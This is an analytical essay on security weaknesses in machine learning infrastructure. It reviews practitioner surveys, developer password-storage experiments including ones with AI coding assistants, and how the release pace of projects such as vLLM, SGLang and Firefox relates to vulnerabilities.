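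The "academia" in the title refers to 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University who responded to a poster seeking security enthusiasts. Fourteen had already tried capture-the-flag exercises, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden code. Nine had learned about cryptography from these exercises, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. The students then tried two new exercises, one of which involved corrupting a chatbot's training data. Nobody solved that one, but twelve solved the other, which was easier. Afterwards, more of the students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. A short exercise can evidently change what people think, at least if they already like security, but the study did not measure whether the students later wrote safer code.

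*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) is more relevant to infrastructure because it asked about loading model files shared by strangers. The researchers recruited people from universities and industry without telling them that the survey was about security. The results cover only the 53 of 62 respondents who had loaded or shared models. They rated how comfortable they would be running four short scripts, from 1 to 10, and explained any discomfort.

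Two scripts used Keras, a library for building neural networks, and differed only in whether the safe_mode setting was on. The other two used PyTorch and differed in the weights_only setting, which restricts a file's contents to the model's numbers.

| Setting | Average comfort when off | Average comfort when on | Worried about hidden code when off | Worried about hidden code when on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
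| Keras, safe_mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

With its setting off, PyTorch loads an unrestricted pickle, but only about half of the participants worried about hidden code in that case, compared with 83% for the Keras script with safe mode off. Many practitioners evidently know that a model file can contain hostile code, but they are more likely to think of it when they see the word "safe". The settings' names may not explain the whole difference, since the libraries also work differently. The survey also listed security among the possible reasons for discomfort, which probably prompted some participants who would not have thought of it at work.

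Some of the participants' comfort was misplaced. The same researchers found ways for a malicious file to run code in Keras despite safe mode. Almost three quarters of the participants said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a site that scans them, such as Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's scanners labelled two of the researchers' malicious test files "Safe". Even practitioners who know to use safe mode and download from a reputable site could therefore lose control of their machines.

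### Three barriers inside companies

An older study, *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), looks most closely at causes. Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers who had worked on predictive models for companies. They recruited nearly all of them through the freelancing site Upwork, paid $89 for an interview of up to 90 minutes, and left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Each interview covered the participant's education and current project, then security in general, then adversarial machine learning. Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

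One of the three barriers Mink and colleagues identified was that institutions gave people little reason to learn about attacks on models. Machine learning changes so fast that participants learned mainly what their projects, employers and degrees required, which rarely included these attacks. The security training that employers required covered topics like passwords and phishing emails. One participant took security courses only to convince big clients that the company cared about privacy.

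The main exception was a defence contractor who saw attacks on models regularly. Even this contractor's clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it. For practitioners who wanted to learn more, most of the material was in research papers, which several found hard to understand or apply. Company talks and hackathons could have helped, but nobody remembered one that dealt with attacks on models.

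Another barrier was that participants could not assess their own risk. They tested their models for accuracy, and one offered colleagues a treat if they could break a model. But only one participant had tested a model against deliberate attacks before release, and none monitored their models for attacks. Some also misunderstood how the attacks work. One participant, whose company let outsiders send requests to its models, thought an attacker would have to get deep into the company's systems to fool the models. An attacker can often find a misleading input just by sending requests and studying the answers.

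The last barrier was that companies' structures and goals favoured other work. A participant who worked on logistics predictions said that short project deadlines left "no time nor energy" for defences. The defence contractor said that a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and one participant said that a bank would not accept this because it would lose money.

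Separation between teams made the problem worse. Data scientists often did not know how another team had collected or checked their data, but treated it as safe because it came from inside the company or from a client. Several had no contact with their company's security staff, and one who worked in banking had never done a project with them. When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting the models, participants named the security team, the web developers or the owner of the company. One said, "There's no person as such". A few did security work without being asked. One software engineer, for example, removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right. Others did only what their company's rules required.

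These interviews show that the barriers exist, but 21 people are too few to show how common they are. Freelancers may also have less contact with a company's security team than permanent staff, so the study may overstate the separation. The evidence of misunderstanding is in one respect stronger than the evidence about deadlines, because participants revealed their mistakes as they talked, while the interviewers had to rely on participants' own accounts of how busy they were.

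### Earlier studies

Industry had only recently begun to think about attacks on models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though in some small ones the same person did both jobs. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but one security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models.

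Many security analysts also assumed that popular libraries such as PyTorch had already been thoroughly tested against attacks, because large companies published them. PyTorch's developers relied on operators to protect the traffic between machines, so each side could believe that the other had dealt with security.

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) used an online survey to measure security awareness. Appel's literature review, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), reports that almost two thirds of the participants rated security as important or very important. Yet 24% had heard of none of the four common attacks in the questionnaire. Appel attributes much of this lack of knowledge to how little universities teach about the subject.

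For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked people at small European companies to draw their systems and mark where an attack might happen. About half doubted that anyone would have the motive or the ability to attack their models. Nearly all mentioned ordinary protections such as passwords and encryption. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger follow-up survey that tested statistically which people and organisations took more precautions.

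| Study | Participants | Evidence about knowledge | Evidence about incentives and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, 18 of them large | 5 had working knowledge of attacks on models | 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at companies with under 200 staff | Self-rated knowledge was a poor guide to understanding | 4 left responsibility to others; 13 of 14 listed performance as a company goal, 6 listed security |
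| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | 34.5% reported knowledge of security, 82% of machine learning | People took more precautions if they had experienced an attack or expected one |

The studies found that practitioners knew little about security, but they differ more on why. Kumar and colleagues emphasised missing tools and guidance, and Boenisch and colleagues set out to measure awareness, while Mink and colleagues found that companies gave their staff little reason or time to use what they knew. Part of this disagreement comes from the questions, because asking people which attacks they have heard of will reveal gaps in their knowledge, while asking about obstacles will lead them to mention deadlines.

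Grosse and colleagues found that people who said they knew about attacks on machine learning reported more precautions, such as documentation and plans for responding to incidents. So did people whose organisations had used machine learning for longer. But as Grosse and colleagues point out, knowing about attacks could make people more concerned, and concern could also lead them to read about attacks.

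Company size made no clear difference to the number of precautions taken. If a shortage of staff were the main obstacle, large companies should have taken more, since they can more easily afford specialists. However, Kumar and colleagues found that only large companies and government bodies were ready to assign staff. Both results could be true if large companies can afford specialists but seldom see a reason to hire them.

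### Would training be enough?

Some evidence supports the view that engineers mainly need training. Several of Mink and colleagues' participants wanted to learn more as soon as they heard that attackers could target models. Many also had misconceptions that a good course could correct. An engineer who misunderstands an attack will protect the wrong thing, even if they are willing and have plenty of time.

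But the participants had mostly learned what their work required of them. Their ignorance was therefore partly a result of incentives, so the two explanations, lack of expertise and incentives, are hard to separate. This also suggests that the effects of a single course would fade. An engineer who learns about attacks and then spends a year on projects that don't involve them will probably forget most of it.

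Suppose a company trains all its engineers but gives none of them the job of protecting its models. Those who already do this work unasked will do it better. Those who follow the company's rules will carry on as before, because the rules have not changed, and those with impossible deadlines will still have no time. Training would therefore help mainly a conscientious minority. If the company instead gives one untrained engineer the job and a day a week to do it, that engineer has a reason to learn, though progress may be slow. Assigning the work seems more important than training, but the interviews can't prove this, because nobody compared companies that did one with companies that did the other.

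Mink and colleagues suggest that companies clearly assign responsibility for defending models against attacks, encourage enthusiasts within machine learning teams to promote security, and teach everyone the basics. They warn that people neglect security when it has no named owner but their other tasks do, and that appointing an expert can lead everyone else to stop thinking about the problem.

Security experts are scarce. Mink and colleagues cite a survey of app developers in which fewer than a quarter had access to one, although involving an expert was associated with more frequent security updates. In their own sample, only the defence contractor had colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning. Many participants said they would gladly use defences that came with the libraries and cloud services they already used. Built-in defences would spare thousands of companies from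 each finding an expert, but they would leave the work to the libraries' maintainers, who may have no more time or reward for it than their users.

Some practitioners may have been right to do little about attacks. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that concern in industry is low because companies give few outsiders access to their models, so there is little to attack. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common reason for dismissing the threat of corrupted training data was likewise that outsiders could not reach the data. This fits the explanation that code is safe in its original setting and becomes dangerous elsewhere. The argument is much less reassuring for a company that puts an inference server behind a public chatbot, where any visitor can send input to the model.

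### Ordinary flaws and the people who maintain the tools

The main weakness of these studies as evidence about insecure software is that their questions were mostly about attacks on models. Mink and colleagues excluded threats that are not unique to machine learning. An engineer who has never heard of adversarial machine learning may still know that a server needs a password, so the studies' figures for ignorance can't be applied to flaws like ShadowMQ. The findings about deadlines and responsibility probably apply better to such flaws, since a company that has nobody to protect its models may well have nobody to check its messaging code.

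Practitioners often brought up ordinary security. Grosse and colleagues asked participants about the most pressing security challenges and classified 35 of the concerns as ordinary security, such as access control and flaws in open-source packages, and only 21 as attacks on models. Of the 139 participants, 24 said someone had bypassed their AI systems, but only five described an attack on a model. Others described data breaches, or intruders who had hijacked their machines to mine cryptocurrency.

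Bieringer and colleagues asked one participant about backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The participant thought of malicious Python packages instead. The researchers counted this as mixing up two subjects, but malicious packages are a real danger because they let an attacker run code directly.

However, few people seem to have regarded their software as the greatest danger. Kumar and colleagues gave organisations a list of 11 kinds of attack and asked which would affect them most. Ten chose corrupting training data, and none chose exploiting software dependencies. Each organisation could pick only one, so many may have considered attacks on dependencies the second most serious.

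The participants in these studies were also mostly users of machine learning libraries, but a library's maintainers decide whether it opens a port or loads a pickle by default. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (2024) used more suitable questions in a survey and 22 interviews with maintainers of open-source software in general. The interviewers asked who deals with vulnerabilities in each project, what makes this difficult, and why maintainers don't use some of the security features that hosting platforms offer. Asking the same questions of maintainers like SGLang's, who did not answer CERT/CC, could show whether they lacked time, disagreed about the danger or never saw the messages.

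Maintainers' replies to vulnerability reports give some indication of how they think about security. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reported three flaws in Skops, a library for saving models more safely than pickle does. Skops's maintainers worked with the researchers to fix all three and released the fixes.

The researchers found that Keras silently ignored safe mode when it loaded files in an older format. They reported this to Google's open-source security team, which coordinates reports for the project. The team marked the problem as infeasible to fix, explaining that safe mode was not reliable enough to count as a security barrier and was "maybe a poor name". It added that Keras's developers might disagree. The developers did disagree, and extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3.

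Both groups at Google knew about the danger but disagreed about how much protection the setting should guarantee. Meanwhile, users kept trusting its name. Training the maintainers would not have settled the disagreement. A more accurate name or a clear warning might have helped users, since a single word had a large effect on how safe they felt.

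## Experiments on what makes developers write secure code

Audits and interviews can show that insecure code and tight deadlines often occur together, but not that the deadlines are the cause, since hurried projects may also have less experienced developers. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning developers to conditions, so that the groups are alike on average in skill and motivation. If one group then writes much safer code, the condition is probably the cause.

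Most of these experiments are about storing passwords. A website should store a hash of each password, a code calculated from the password that is impractical to reverse. If it stored the readable password instead, anyone who stole the database could use it at once. Adding a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it stops attackers from looking up the hash in a precomputed list. Ready-made functions such as bcrypt both salt and hash passwords.

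### Asking for security

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, paid 40 computer science students €100 each to spend up to eight hours programming user registration for a social network. They asked half the students to store users' passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about the usability of programming tools, without mentioning security. None of the 20 students in the second group stored the passwords securely, compared with 12 of the 20 who were asked to.

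The request mainly affected whether students tried to write a secure solution. Fourteen of those who received it tried, compared with two of the others. Naiakshina and colleagues estimated that the odds of trying (the number who tried divided by the number who did not) were about 19 times higher with the request. With so few students, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 220.

Of the 28 students who failed to store the passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to do a similar job for a photo-sharing site, and left one out of the statistics because he suspected the job was a study. Of the 21 freelancers who were asked for security, 13 submitted a secure solution,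 compared with 4 of the 21 who were not asked. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew it was research, and got much the same result.

| Participants | Secure without a request | Secure with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |
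| Freelancers free to use AI assistants, 2024 | 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

These results are some evidence against the explanation that developers write insecure code because they don't expect real users. The freelancers in the 2019 experiment expected real users, and most still left the passwords unprotected until the client asked. They did slightly better than the students, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

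Developers with permanent jobs may be more careful. Naiakshina's doctoral thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), compared the students and freelancers with 36 developers employed by companies. The company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, but the request still made a significant difference to them.

Requests for security seem to have worked both by reminding developers of it and by making it part of what the client was paying for. Eight of the 20 students who did not get the request did not know that hashing and salting were important. Ten freelancers said the client should include security in the task description. One of them, when asked to fix his solution, replied that he could not find password encryption in the requirements.

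An experiment on code review comes closer to isolating the effect of a reminder about security. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of code containing two vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and used MD5, an outdated hash function. Some reviewers received no special instructions, while others learned that the researchers were interested in security. All reviewers had the same reward, a $5 donation to charity.

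| Vulnerability | Found without instructions | Found when told to look for security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated hash function | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Counting both vulnerabilities together, the share that reviewers found rose from 12% to 54%, so detection became between four and five times as likely. Braz and colleagues describe it as eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. Two further groups also received a security checklist, one with 22 items and one with only the seven relevant to the code. Neither list produced a significant further improvement.

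Telling people to look for security flaws also hints that there are some to find, so the effect may be smaller in everyday work, where most code changes contain none. Because Braz and colleagues removed other faults from the code, the experiment can't show whether reviewers who focus on security overlook ordinary bugs.

### Pay and time

The 2019 experiment also varied the freelancers' pay. Of the 22 offered €200, 11 submitted a secure solution at first, compared with 6 of the 20 offered €100. This difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. It would have needed about 90 people at each level of pay to detect a rise from 30% to 50% four times out of five.

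The fee was also the same whether or not the solution was secure, so the experiment tested whether better-paid people take more care. It did not test whether people do security work when they are paid specifically for it. That question matters more for machine learning, because a well-paid researcher may still get no credit for fixing a vulnerability.

Pay did affect whether freelancers accepted the job. When the job description asked for security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted it for €100 and 14 of 20 for €200, a significant difference. Without the request, 12 of 18 accepted the lower fee. Freelancers evidently treat security as extra work, and one asked for another €20 to add it. The refusals also weaken the comparison between the groups. Freelancers who accepted a job that mentioned security may have been more confident about security from the start, which may have made the request look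 more effective than it was. The student experiment did not have this problem, because the students signed up before they knew which condition they would be in.

None of these experiments varied the deadline, so they do not directly test whether time pressure causes insecure code. They show that code can be insecure without time pressure. The students had eight hours and used about five on average. The freelancers had no fixed deadline, and when the client asked them to add security afterwards, half did so within about three hours. One called the change "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, using MD5 without a salt.

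In the code review experiment, people who spent longer were more likely to notice the passwords in the error log, but not significantly more likely to notice the outdated hash function. They chose how long to spend, so the link with passwords may only mean that careful people take more time. An experimenter would have to assign short and long deadlines at random to find out whether time itself helps.

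### Knowledge

Asking developers for security gets them to try, but some don't know how to provide it. In the 2019 experiment, 18 freelancers first stored the passwords as readable text and were then asked to fix this. Twelve switched to hashing. Three encrypted the passwords, which lets anyone who obtains the key recover them. The other three used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different alphabet, so anyone can reverse it. One of these three explained that "the clear password is not visible".

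Even the solutions that counted as secure were often poor. Naiakshina and colleagues scored each solution from 0 to 7, with 6 matching the industry standard. Of the 21 freelancers who had the request from the start, 13 used some kind of hashing, but only five scored 6, compared with two of the 21 without the request. By this stricter measure, the request made much less difference.

Experience did not clearly help. Among the students, neither years of programming in Java nor the number of security courses had a significant effect, although the sample was small and few students had much of either. In the code review experiment, 16 people missed the outdated hash function despite being told to look for security flaws. Seven of them blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

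Better tools can make up for some of this. Half of the students used Spring, a programming framework with built-in password protection, and the other half had to assemble their own. All seven who succeeded with Spring scored 6, while the five who succeeded without it scored between 2 and 6. Naiakshina reports that the framework had a significant effect among the company developers too. But none of the ten students who used Spring without being asked for secure storage protected the passwords, because they had to turn the protection on themselves.

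Warnings seem to help too. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment by Gorski and others with 53 GitHub users, in which 73% of those who received a warning and advice from a programming library improved their insecure code. Asking developers to think harder about the task is less effective. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues had half of 138 developers write down how their password code should behave before they wrote it. This had only a small positive effect, and many developers who were confident in their knowledge still stored the passwords insecurely.

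### AI coding assistants

An AI assistant could supply the missing knowledge. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task with 80 freelancers between February and June 2024. They assigned 20 people to each of four groups, which differed in whether the instructions asked for secure storage and whether they asked participants to use an AI tool, though everyone was free to use one.

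| Instructions | Secure first submissions | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither request | 4 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use AI | 2 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 16 of 20 | 4.0 |
| Both requests | 14 of 20 | 3.3 |

Asking for security still had a large effect, and telling people to use AI was not a substitute for asking. Afterwards, 31 of the 40 freelancers who had been asked for security said they would have provided it anyway, but only 6 of the 40 who had not been asked actually provided it. This is a good reason to be cautious about what developers tell interviewers.

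Yardim and colleagues also ran the task with 21 students and recorded their screens. One student, who had not been asked to make the code secure, asked ChatGPT for help with checking passwords. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt among other suggestions, and the student adopted all of them except bcrypt. Two students who had been asked for security could not install bcrypt, asked ChatGPT for something simpler and ended up with weaker protection.

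In the freelance group asked both to use AI and to write secure code, people who used AI scored much higher than those who did not. Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI improves security when developers receive suitable instructions. But the seven non-users in this group had ignored a direct instruction to use AI, and six of them had also ignored or misunderstood the one about security, so they may have scored lower because they were less careful. In the group asked only for security, the gap was much smaller, with the 11 people who chose to use AI averaging 4.2 points and the nine who did not averaging 3.7.

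Earlier experiments on AI coding assistants had mixed results. According to Yardim and colleagues, Perry and others found that people who used an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Asare and others found a possible benefit from GitHub Copilot on a complex task. These assistants were all far weaker than current ones, which may well hash passwords without being asked. An assistant that did so would act as a safe default, so the developer's attention would matter less.

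### Applying this to machine learning

The experiments used short tasks, mostly in Java, and few if any of the participants were machine learning engineers. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith argue in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (2022) that students are adequate stand-ins for testing whether a measure helps, but not for measuring how well professionals perform. The similar effects in all their samples support this for password tasks, but it is less certain for other tasks.

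Storing a password safely takes a few lines of code that a developer can copy from a website, and it costs the client almost nothing. Replacing pickle throughout an inference server may mean redesigning how its programs communicate, and could slow the server down. A developer who competes on speed would then have a reason to refuse the change that the participants in these experiments did not have.

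The requests also came from people who were paying for the work or running it. A company can give its engineers such an instruction, but users of free software usually can't instruct its developers. CERT/CC told SGLang's maintainers about specific flaws and got no reply, so a request from someone with no authority over the project may achieve little.

There seems to be no comparable experiment with machine learning engineers. A good one would ask people who have worked on inference servers to connect two programs over a network. The quickest way to do this would be to use ZeroMQ's recv_pyobj, the function behind the ShadowMQ flaw. The researchers would measure the server's speed and then try to take it over with a malicious message.

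The experiment would vary five conditions independently and at random. Some participants would be asked to make their code secure, and some would get a note saying that the function unpickles whatever it receives. The bonus would depend either on speed alone or also on whether the server withstood the attack. The deadline could be one day or three, and the instructions could describe either a private research cluster or a public service. Because every participant would contribute to every comparison, about 180 people would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in any of them.

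A task lasting a few days could not reproduce the pressure to publish, but a conference could study it. Before deciding on papers, the conference could randomly choose half of the authors who plan to release code and ask them to state whether the code is safe to expose to a network. Researchers could then test the released code from both groups. The authors' careers would depend on their papers, and the conference would have the authority to make them take the request seriously.

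## Release pace and security in commercial AI projects

None of the experiments with developers varied the deadline, so evidence about speed has to come from real projects, especially ones that changed how often they release. People who blame speed for insecure software may mean that a project releases new versions often, or that it releases code before anyone has checked its security, which can happen even with one release a year. A project can also gain users faster than maintainers and leave vulnerability reports unanswered, however rarely it releases. Releasing less often would not help with unanswered reports, and would help with unchecked code only if somebody used the extra time to check it.

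### How often AI projects release

vLLM has had a new version about every two weeks since November 2025, according to Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*. Luu works at Inferact, the company that vLLM's developers founded. In June 2026 they merged 1,918 commits, or 64 a day. The release notes show how many commits and contributors went into each version.

| Version | Commits | Contributors |
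|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.8.0 (2025) | 523 | 166 |
| vLLM 0.9.2 (July 2025) | 452 | 167 |
| vLLM 0.11.1 | 1,456 | 449 |
| vLLM 0.12.0 | 474 | 213 |
| vLLM 0.13.0 | 442 | 207 |
| vLLM 0.20.0 | 752 | 320 |
| vLLM 0.21.0 | 367 | 202 |
| vLLM 0.22.0 (May 2026) | 459 | 230 |
| vLLM 0.25.0 | 558 | 232 |
| vLLM 0.26.0 | 411 | 212 |
| vLLM 0.27.0 | 561 | 242 |
| *v0.29.0* | 594 | 277 |

The nine versions from 0.12.0 onwards average 513 commits each, about as many as version 0.8.0 and roughly a third as many as version 0.11.1. The two-week schedule therefore keeps each release to a manageable size as the project grows. Luu gives this as one reason for the schedule, because a developer tracing a new fault has to search about 500 commits instead of several thousand. The June total would imply nearly 900 commits per release, so the release notes probably leave some out.

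Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, is released even more often. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists five releases between 29 October and 21 November 2026, three to twelve days apart. Most of the changes add models or improve speed and compatibility, and the notes do not label any change as a security fix.

SGLang's release pace has to be estimated from its version numbers. Version 0.5.3 is dated 6 October 2025 (SGLang, 2025), and version 0.5.10 was out by the following April, or about one version a month. The project has since reached version 0.5.23, so the average gap between versions has shrunk to three weeks or less.

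These projects release faster than older software projects, but the number of releases does not show how carefully anyone read the code.

### Firefox before and after rapid releases

The best-known test of how frequent releases affect security comes from the web browser Firefox. Until 2011, a new version could spend a year in early testing and another in public testing. In June 2011 its maker, Mozilla, began releasing a version with new features every six weeks. Mozilla also kept a slower edition for large organisations and gave it a year of security fixes but no new features.

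*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared the two editions by matching public vulnerability records with Mozilla's bug database and counting the flaws that affected each edition while it was current. Each version of the fast edition added an average of 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, while each update to the slow edition added about 4,700. If new code were the main source of known vulnerabilities, the fast edition should have had far more.

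The fast edition had 465 flaws and the slow edition had 420. All but 45 of the fast edition's flaws were in code that the two editions shared, and only five of those 45 originated in the version where people found them. On average, 97% of the flaws affecting a fast version were in code older than that version.

Clark and colleagues conclude that Firefox's frequent releases did not make it noticeably less secure, and may have protected it. They explain this by saying that attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code. A new version therefore has a "honeymoon" period before anyone finds its flaws, and frequent changes may keep renewing that period.

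The first conclusion has better evidence than the second. Mozilla rebuilt the slow edition from the fast one about once a year, so it was not a pure control. A flaw added in fast version 12 would also have been in the slow edition based on version 17, and would have counted as shared. Six weeks is also a short time to find flaws. A flaw found in the seventh week counts as old, even though it is still in the product and the rapid schedule may have caused it.

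The overall rate of disclosure rose from 22 flaws every six weeks in the two years before the change to 30 afterwards, or closer to 33 after correcting for a few entries that cover less than six weeks. Most of these flaws were in older code, so the new code does not explain most of the rise. More people may have been looking for flaws, since Mozilla was paying outsiders for them. Clark and colleagues counted disclosed flaws, not attacks, so their data cannot show whether criminals exploited Firefox more or less often after the change.

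A Firefox developer's blog post, *Rapid releases and security*, argues that the six-week release schedule helped security overall. A team that missed a release had to wait only six weeks for the next, so it felt less pressure to rush in half-finished features. Security reviews also happened earlier and more steadily, instead of twenty falling due in one month. Luu makes the same point about missed releases in vLLM, whose contributors can "just catch the next one in two weeks".

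Mantyla, Khomh and colleagues (2013) point out in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* that rapid releases leave less time for testing and fixing bugs. They cite early results in which Mozilla's rapid releases fixed a smaller proportion of reported bugs than its traditional ones. Those results cover bugs in general, and Mozilla may have fixed security flaws before other bugs.

Although Mozilla released Firefox often, a change took up to 18 weeks to reach ordinary users, because each version spent six weeks in development, six being stabilised and six in public testing. Mozilla kept up this pace by working on several versions at once, and testers still had at least 12 weeks with each one.

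vLLM's process is much shorter. On a Monday, the release manager picks the recent commit with the best test results. Developers can add urgent changes until Wednesday, and the version comes out when it passes its tests, ideally the same week. A new feature may therefore reach users within days of joining the main code, and normally does so within about three weeks. vLLM releases three times as often as Firefox did, but outsiders have far less time to find a flaw before it reaches users. The Firefox study is good evidence that frequent releases can be safe when every version still gets months of testing. It says little about releases with only a few days of testing.

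The honeymoon before attackers find a new inference server's first vulnerability may be shorter too. Clark and colleagues warn that reused code gives attackers a head start because attackers already know it. Developers of inference servers copy code from one another, which is how the ShadowMQ flaw spread, so a new server can contain code that attackers have already studied elsewhere.

### How quickly fixes reach users

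After somebody reports a flaw, users remain exposed for

t = t(repair) + t(release) + t(install),

the time it takes to write the fix, publish it and install it. A faster schedule shortens only the middle term. If developers finish fixes at random times, a fix waits on average half the interval between releases. That is three weeks on a six-week schedule and one week on vLLM's.

A project can avoid even this wait by publishing an urgent fix outside its schedule. Mozilla's *Rapidly Leveling up Firefox Security* describes how the company fixed a flaw from Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, in under 21 hours. It responded similarly fast in 2025, after two researchers had signed up to attack Firefox at the contest. Mozilla credits the well-coordinated work of release engineers, testers and security experts in several places. A small project could not easily assemble such a team, even if it adopted the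 six-week schedule.

Competition also affects how quickly vendors fix flaws they share. Arora and colleagues found evidence of separate effects from direct rivals in the same market and from vendors in other markets whose products had the same flaw. A plausible reason for the second effect is that attackers can use any vendor's patch to find the flaw in the other products, so the other vendors have to hurry even if they don't compete for the same customers.

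Competition evidently does not guarantee that projects will fix security flaws quickly. SGLang competes directly with vLLM, but its fixes for the ShadowMQ flaw were still incomplete a year after Meta's patch.

vLLM's release notes give some indication of how long its fixes take. The Security section of *v0.29.0* lists eight numbered changes. They include a limit on an input that could overload the server, and the removal of passwords from its logs. GitHub numbers proposals in the order that people submit them. One of the eight, a missing check on the length of users' input, has a number close to those of changes that came out in version 0.25.0. It therefore seems to have waited for about four releases, or two months if the schedule held. The other seven have later numbers. A release every two weeks did not help with the older fix while it was waiting for somebody to finish or approve it.

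The cause of the delay is clearer for SGLang. The project was releasing about once a month while its maintainers left CERT/CC's messages unanswered, so the delay was in producing a fix, not in releasing it.

*An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how long even trivial security requests take in open-source projects in general. It examined public requests and comments about security policies, most of which asked a project to add one. The median time to close them was seven days, but the average was 81 because some stayed open for years. The study left out requests that were still open, so the true times are longer. GitHub supplies a template for the policy, so most of the delay was probably spent waiting for a maintainer's attention.

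For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) trained a program to recognise security discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face. It found 312,868 in 4,636 AI projects. The yearly number on GitHub more than doubled from 2022 to 2023 and reached 83,561 in 2024. Across both sites, only 320 discussions, about one in a thousand, referred to a CVE.

Most of these discussions are not about vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Nguyen and colleagues read a sample of 753, and the most common subject, in about a third of them, was incompatible software that caused crashes or instability. They count this as a security issue because it makes a system unavailable. Before the analysis, they removed about 13% of the posts they had drawn for the sample because these did not concern security. The rise in the number of discussions partly reflects growth in AI projects and users, so it does not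 show that AI software became less secure.

The sample is more informative about which problems get fixed. Solutions involving dependencies, such as changing to a safer version, appeared in 24% of discussions, almost exactly as often as problems with dependencies. Problems with models' inputs and outputs were also common, but Nguyen and colleagues found few concrete solutions to them. Solutions for data that had leaked or been tampered with appeared in fewer than 1% of discussions. Developers can release an updated dependency the same day, but changing the release schedule doesn't help with problems that have no known solution.

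Attackers who read a project's public discussions can also learn of a vulnerability much sooner than companies that wait for it to appear in an official database. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that a vulnerability can take up to 392 days to appear there.

Installing every new version as soon as it is released also carries a risk. Intruders exploited a flaw that let them publish versions of Ultralytics, a popular package of computer vision models, containing hidden programs for mining cryptocurrency. Users noticed that the published package differed from the public source code and warned each other on GitHub. A company that waited a few days to update might have avoided the malicious versions, but the same delay would have left it exposed to any flaw that a genuine update fixed.

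### Cases that people blame on speed

In 2026, vLLM's developers released version 0.20.0 and had to issue two emergency patches within days. One fault broke a model on certain NVIDIA chips when an operator split it across several GPUs, and the other made a different model much slower. These faults look like a result of haste, particularly because the release had more commits than any other in the table since the two-week schedule began.

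Luu attributes the faults more specifically to the project's lack of a system for running complete models on that hardware before a release. Waiting another month would not have revealed them unless somebody had used the time to run those tests. The developers kept the two-week schedule and built the missing system. Every candidate version must now pass the general tests, a speed test and a test of the models' answers, and Luu writes that the team delays a release if no candidate passes.

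None of these three requirements is specifically a security check, although some of the general tests may cover security. As with vLLM's earlier hardening work, the new safeguards responded to faults that users notice. Automatic security checks would fit the same schedule. vLLM's notes for version 0.9.2 already list a ban on certain pickle imports, about two months after the flaw in the old engine received its CVE. Checking a rule like this takes almost no time per change, so a project can apply it to 64 changes a day.

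The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a better example of a project released before its security work was finished. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. The first specification stated that authentication and authorization, which establish who is connecting and what they may do, were not yet part of the core protocol. Authorization rules followed in March 2025. A revision in June required clients to state which server an access token (a temporary key) was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain a token meant for another server.

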